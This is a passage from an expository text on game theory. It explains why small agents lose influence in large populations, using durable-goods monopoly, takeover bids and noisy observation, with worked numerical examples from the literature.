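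With 1,000 buyers at each value, one stubborn buyer still costs the seller only 5, but waiting for him now delays sales worth 130,000. The seller's threat to wait is therefore credible only if a period's delay reduces the value of those sales by less than about 0.004%. Pacman is an equilibrium for any finite number of buyers if the periods are short enough, but with periods of any fixed length, it stops being one when there are enough buyers. The two theorems take these limits in different orders, since Gul and his co-authors start with infinitely many buyers and then shorten the periods.

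Bagnoli and colleagues concluded that none of the main results about durable-goods monopoly survives with finitely many buyers, including Jeremy Bulow's proposition that renting out a durable good always earns more than selling it. *Bounds on the Profitability of a Durable Good Monopolist* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2014) shows how large the difference can be. If N buyers have values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a single-price monopolist earns at most 1, while a Pacman seller's profit grows like log N and is about 7.5 with 1,000 buyers.

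Pacman is not always the only equilibrium. *Coase versus Pacman* (von der Fehr and Kuhn, 1995) gives conditions under which it is, if the seller is patient enough. It also shows that a smallest unit of money, such as a cent, can bring back Coase's outcome when the buyers are patient. *Inefficient sales delays by a durable-good monopoly* (Montez, 2013) shows that the game with finitely many buyers can have several equilibria, including Coase's. Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma studied a seller who doesn't know her two buyers' exact values, and found a unique equilibrium in which her first price is the lower of the two possible values.

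### What a deadline changes

Berbeglia and colleagues wanted to explain why real sellers of durable goods seem to have some power, but not complete power. They gave the seller a finite number of periods and ignored discounting. With two periods and the same four buyers, the seller earns 260.

In the last period, the remaining buyers accept any price up to their values, so the seller charges the best single price for that group. This determines what each buyer can expect after a refusal in the first period:

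- If the buyer with value 85 and those below her wait, the seller faces 85, 80 and 50, and does best to charge 80.
- If only the buyers with values 80 and 50 wait, she does best to charge 50.

The seller therefore charges 80 in the first period. The buyers with values 100 and 85 accept, because if either refused, the seller would charge 80 again. The buyer with value 80 and the last buyer wait and pay 50 in the second period. The seller gets 160 in the first period and 100 in the second. She needs to know only the list of values and how many people bought, not who has which value.

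With a continuum, a buyer with value 85 who refused the first price of 80 would pay 50 a period later, because her refusal would not change the group the seller faces. Nobody would buy at 80 if the price were about to fall, so the seller could not earn more than 240.

| Seller's profit per four buyers | No deadline, very short periods | Two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly four buyers | up to 315 | 260 |
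| A continuum of buyers | about 200 | 240 |

The deadline helps a seller who faces a continuum of buyers, because she cannot cut the price again after the last period, but it hurts a seller who faces four buyers, because she can no longer threaten to hold out forever.

Berbeglia and colleagues proved that with a deadline, a seller facing finitely many buyers always earns at least the single-price profit and at most twice as much, in equilibria where buyers with higher values never buy later than those with lower values. A buyer who buys before the last period pays at most the best single price for the group made up of herself and everyone with a lower value. In the example these prices are 80, 80, 50 and 50, which add up to 260. Such prices never add up to more than the single-price profit plus the highest buyer value. That value can't exceed the single-price profit, because a single-price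 seller could always sell to the highest-value buyer alone.

The seller can come close to earning twice as much as she would from the best single price. If one buyer has value 100 and 99 others have value 1, no single price earns more than 100. With two periods, she can charge 100 and then 1, and earn 199. The buyer with value 100 buys in the first period because, if he refused, charging 100 again and selling only to him would earn her as much as selling to all 100 buyers for 1.

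The proof also implies that a seller with a deadline can earn at most one buyer's value more than the single-price profit. With 1,000 buyers at each of the four values, the single-price profit is 240,000, so the seller can earn at most 240,100. The finite and continuum games therefore agree as the population grows, unlike in the game without a deadline.

### Shareholders who wait for someone else to sell

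In a takeover, too, a refusal matters only if it changes what happens next. Suppose a firm has 100 shareholders, each with one share worth 10. A raider, an outsider who wants to buy control, could run the firm better and make each share worth 14 if she held at least half the shares.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1980 that small shareholders would not let the raider profit from this. A shareholder who expects the takeover to succeed whatever he does can keep a share that will be worth 14, so he won't sell for less. The raider then gains nothing on the shares she buys and can't recover the cost of bidding. No takeover happens, although it would raise the firm's value by 400.

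Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman replied in 1988 that with finitely many shareholders the raider can make some of them pivotal. If she offers 10 and exactly 50 people sell, each seller knows that if he kept his share, the takeover would fail and the share would be worth 10. Selling is therefore a best response. The other 50 keep their shares, now worth 14, and the raider earns 4 on each of the 50 she buys, which is half of the total improvement. She can get all of it by offering 10 on the condition that everyone sells, since every shareholder is then pivotal.

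Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, shows that the raider can take the whole gain even without this condition if shareholders can split their holdings. Suppose each of the 100 shareholders owns two shares, and she offers only 6 per share. In one equilibrium, each shareholder sells one share and keeps the other, so he gets 6 + 14 = 20. If he kept both, the takeover would fail and he would still have 20. The raider pays 6 each for 100 shares that are worth 14 each, so she gains 800, which is the full increase in the value of all 200 shares.

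These equilibria need a jump, which in the unconditional bids occurs in the firm's value when the raider's stake reaches one half. Segal doubts that real firms behave this way, because a raider with 49% could probably make most of the same improvements. If the value instead rises continuously with her stake, he proves that shareholders in a large firm act almost as if they had no influence, provided that no single reply has much effect on the total number of shares she buys. Auctions and unconditional offers meet this requirement. An offer that lapses if one person refuses does not, because its terms make her purchases drop to zero after a single refusal.

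### Noise that fades slowly enough

Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, treated three problems as cases of one paradox: durable goods, takeovers, and governments that would like to promise a policy but will later be tempted to change it. They showed that the paradox is general in a simple class of such games, and that it disappears if players observe one another's actions with noise. The total noise may vanish as the population grows, so that the limit is still the continuum game, but it must not vanish too fast.

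To see why the speed matters, suppose the raider's offer takes effect if at least K acceptances arrive, and each acceptance independently has a small probability ε of getting lost in the post. A shareholder's reply matters only if exactly K − 1 other acceptances arrive. The table gives the probability of this when the raider chooses K to make it as high as possible.

| Shareholders N | One acceptance in N gets lost | One acceptance in √N gets lost |
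|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 1.3% |

In both columns, the chance that any given acceptance gets lost goes to zero as N grows. But when one in N gets lost, the expected number of lost acceptances stays at one, so the raider can still require everyone to accept and have a good chance of success. When one in √N gets lost, the expected number grows with N. With a million shareholders it is 1,000, and the actual number typically differs from that by about 32, so no choice of K makes it likely that a single reply decides the outcome.

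A shareholder who keeps his share loses only if his reply was decisive. If the chance of that is q, the raider's expected gain is at most 4q per share. With N = 1,000,000 shareholders, this bound is about 1.5 when one acceptance in N gets lost, but only 0.05 when one in √N does.

Segal proved a similar result for any rule the raider might devise. The raider can capture at most a share √((1 − ε)/(Nε)) of the improvement, and this bound goes to zero whenever the expected number of lost acceptances, Nε, goes to infinity. If 1% of acceptances get lost, the bound is about 10% for 10,000 shareholders and 1% for a million. Grossman and Hart's conclusion therefore holds approximately in large firms even if the firm's value jumps or the offer is conditional.

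With a little noise, an observer who sees only the total can thus learn almost exactly what a large population did but almost nothing about any one member. If each of a million people independently acts by mistake 1% of the time, the share who take an action is usually within about 0.01 percentage points of its expected value. One person's choice moves that share by only 0.0001 percentage points, a hundredth as much.

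The seller of plots faces the same problem if some orders go missing. With 1,000 buyers at 100 and 1% of orders lost, she expects about ten missing orders, give or take three, so she can't tell from her sales whether one more buyer is holding out. That buyer therefore has almost no effect on when the price falls.

### Players whom others can identify

A raider might receive a separate reply from each named shareholder instead of a total. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that noise still makes small players negligible in this case, provided that the large player controls a bounded number of actions.

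This condition is there because a raider who makes one decision for the whole firm can let a particular shareholder's reply settle it, but she can't give a million shareholders that much influence at once, since noise limits their total influence on any one decision. A seller who can quote a separate price to each of a million buyers makes a million decisions, so each buyer's reply can fully determine his own price.

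Segal's model allows separate prices and trades, so the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues doesn't cover it. He instead looks at what a person would have after refusing, which depends only on the total that the others trade. As the population grows, the average person's effect on that total goes to zero, and so does the large player's power to use it to punish refusals.

### Noise in a changing population

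Iijima and Oyama applied the idea to the population in which newcomers replace those who leave. Each newcomer now sees only a noisy signal of what the population is doing, such as the choices of ten people drawn at random. The distribution of signals must change gradually as the population's behavior changes.

Suppose newcomers contribute to the public good only if all ten people in their sample do. In a population of a million contributors, one free-rider has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up in a given newcomer's sample. Free-riding still spreads, and quickly once it has begun, because each free-rider appears in the samples of about ten newcomers during an average stay. But most of the damage comes too late to deter the person who started it. With c = 0.3 and r = 0.5 as before, the damage lowers her payoff by at most about 0.11, less than the 0.3 she saves by not contributing, so contributing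 is no longer an equilibrium.

This holds in general. In a large enough population, every equilibrium action is almost optimal for someone who wrongly believes that her own choice affects nobody else's. So no one contributes or chooses any other action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The proof shows that the population's path stays close to that of a continuum, except with a probability that falls exponentially in the population size N. It must show this for all strategies at once, because the number of equilibria can grow with the population.

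Differences in taste don't have the same effect as noisy observation. Dispersed tastes are enough to make the aggregate response continuous in a game played once, but in this model people who observe the population perfectly can still condition their choices on a tiny change in it. Iijima and Oyama note that equilibria based on such reactions survive if the random differences in taste are small enough.

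Noise can also select among equilibria. Suppose that a newcomer's payoff from joining a new market is the share of the population that has joined, while the payoff from staying out is 0.55. With perfect observation and r = 0.1, any population of at least 11 people has an equilibrium in which newcomers join exactly when at least 20% have already joined. It also has equilibria with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and one in which nobody ever joins.

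With slightly noisy observation, a large population and very patient people, only the equilibrium in which nobody joins remains. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a newcomer's signal is exactly 30%. She can't tell whether the market is about to grow or collapse, but Iijima and Oyama show that she should give growth a probability of about 0.7. If the market grows, the share she experiences is spread evenly between 30% and 100%, and if it collapses, between 0 and 30%. Overall, the share is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so joining is worth about 0.5 to her and staying out 0.55. She strictly prefers to stay out, so 30% can't be the threshold, and the same calculation rules out the other thresholds.

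The result holds only if the population grows first and the noise shrinks afterwards. If the population stays fixed and the noise becomes small enough, newcomers can again see exactly what everyone is doing, and the other equilibria return.
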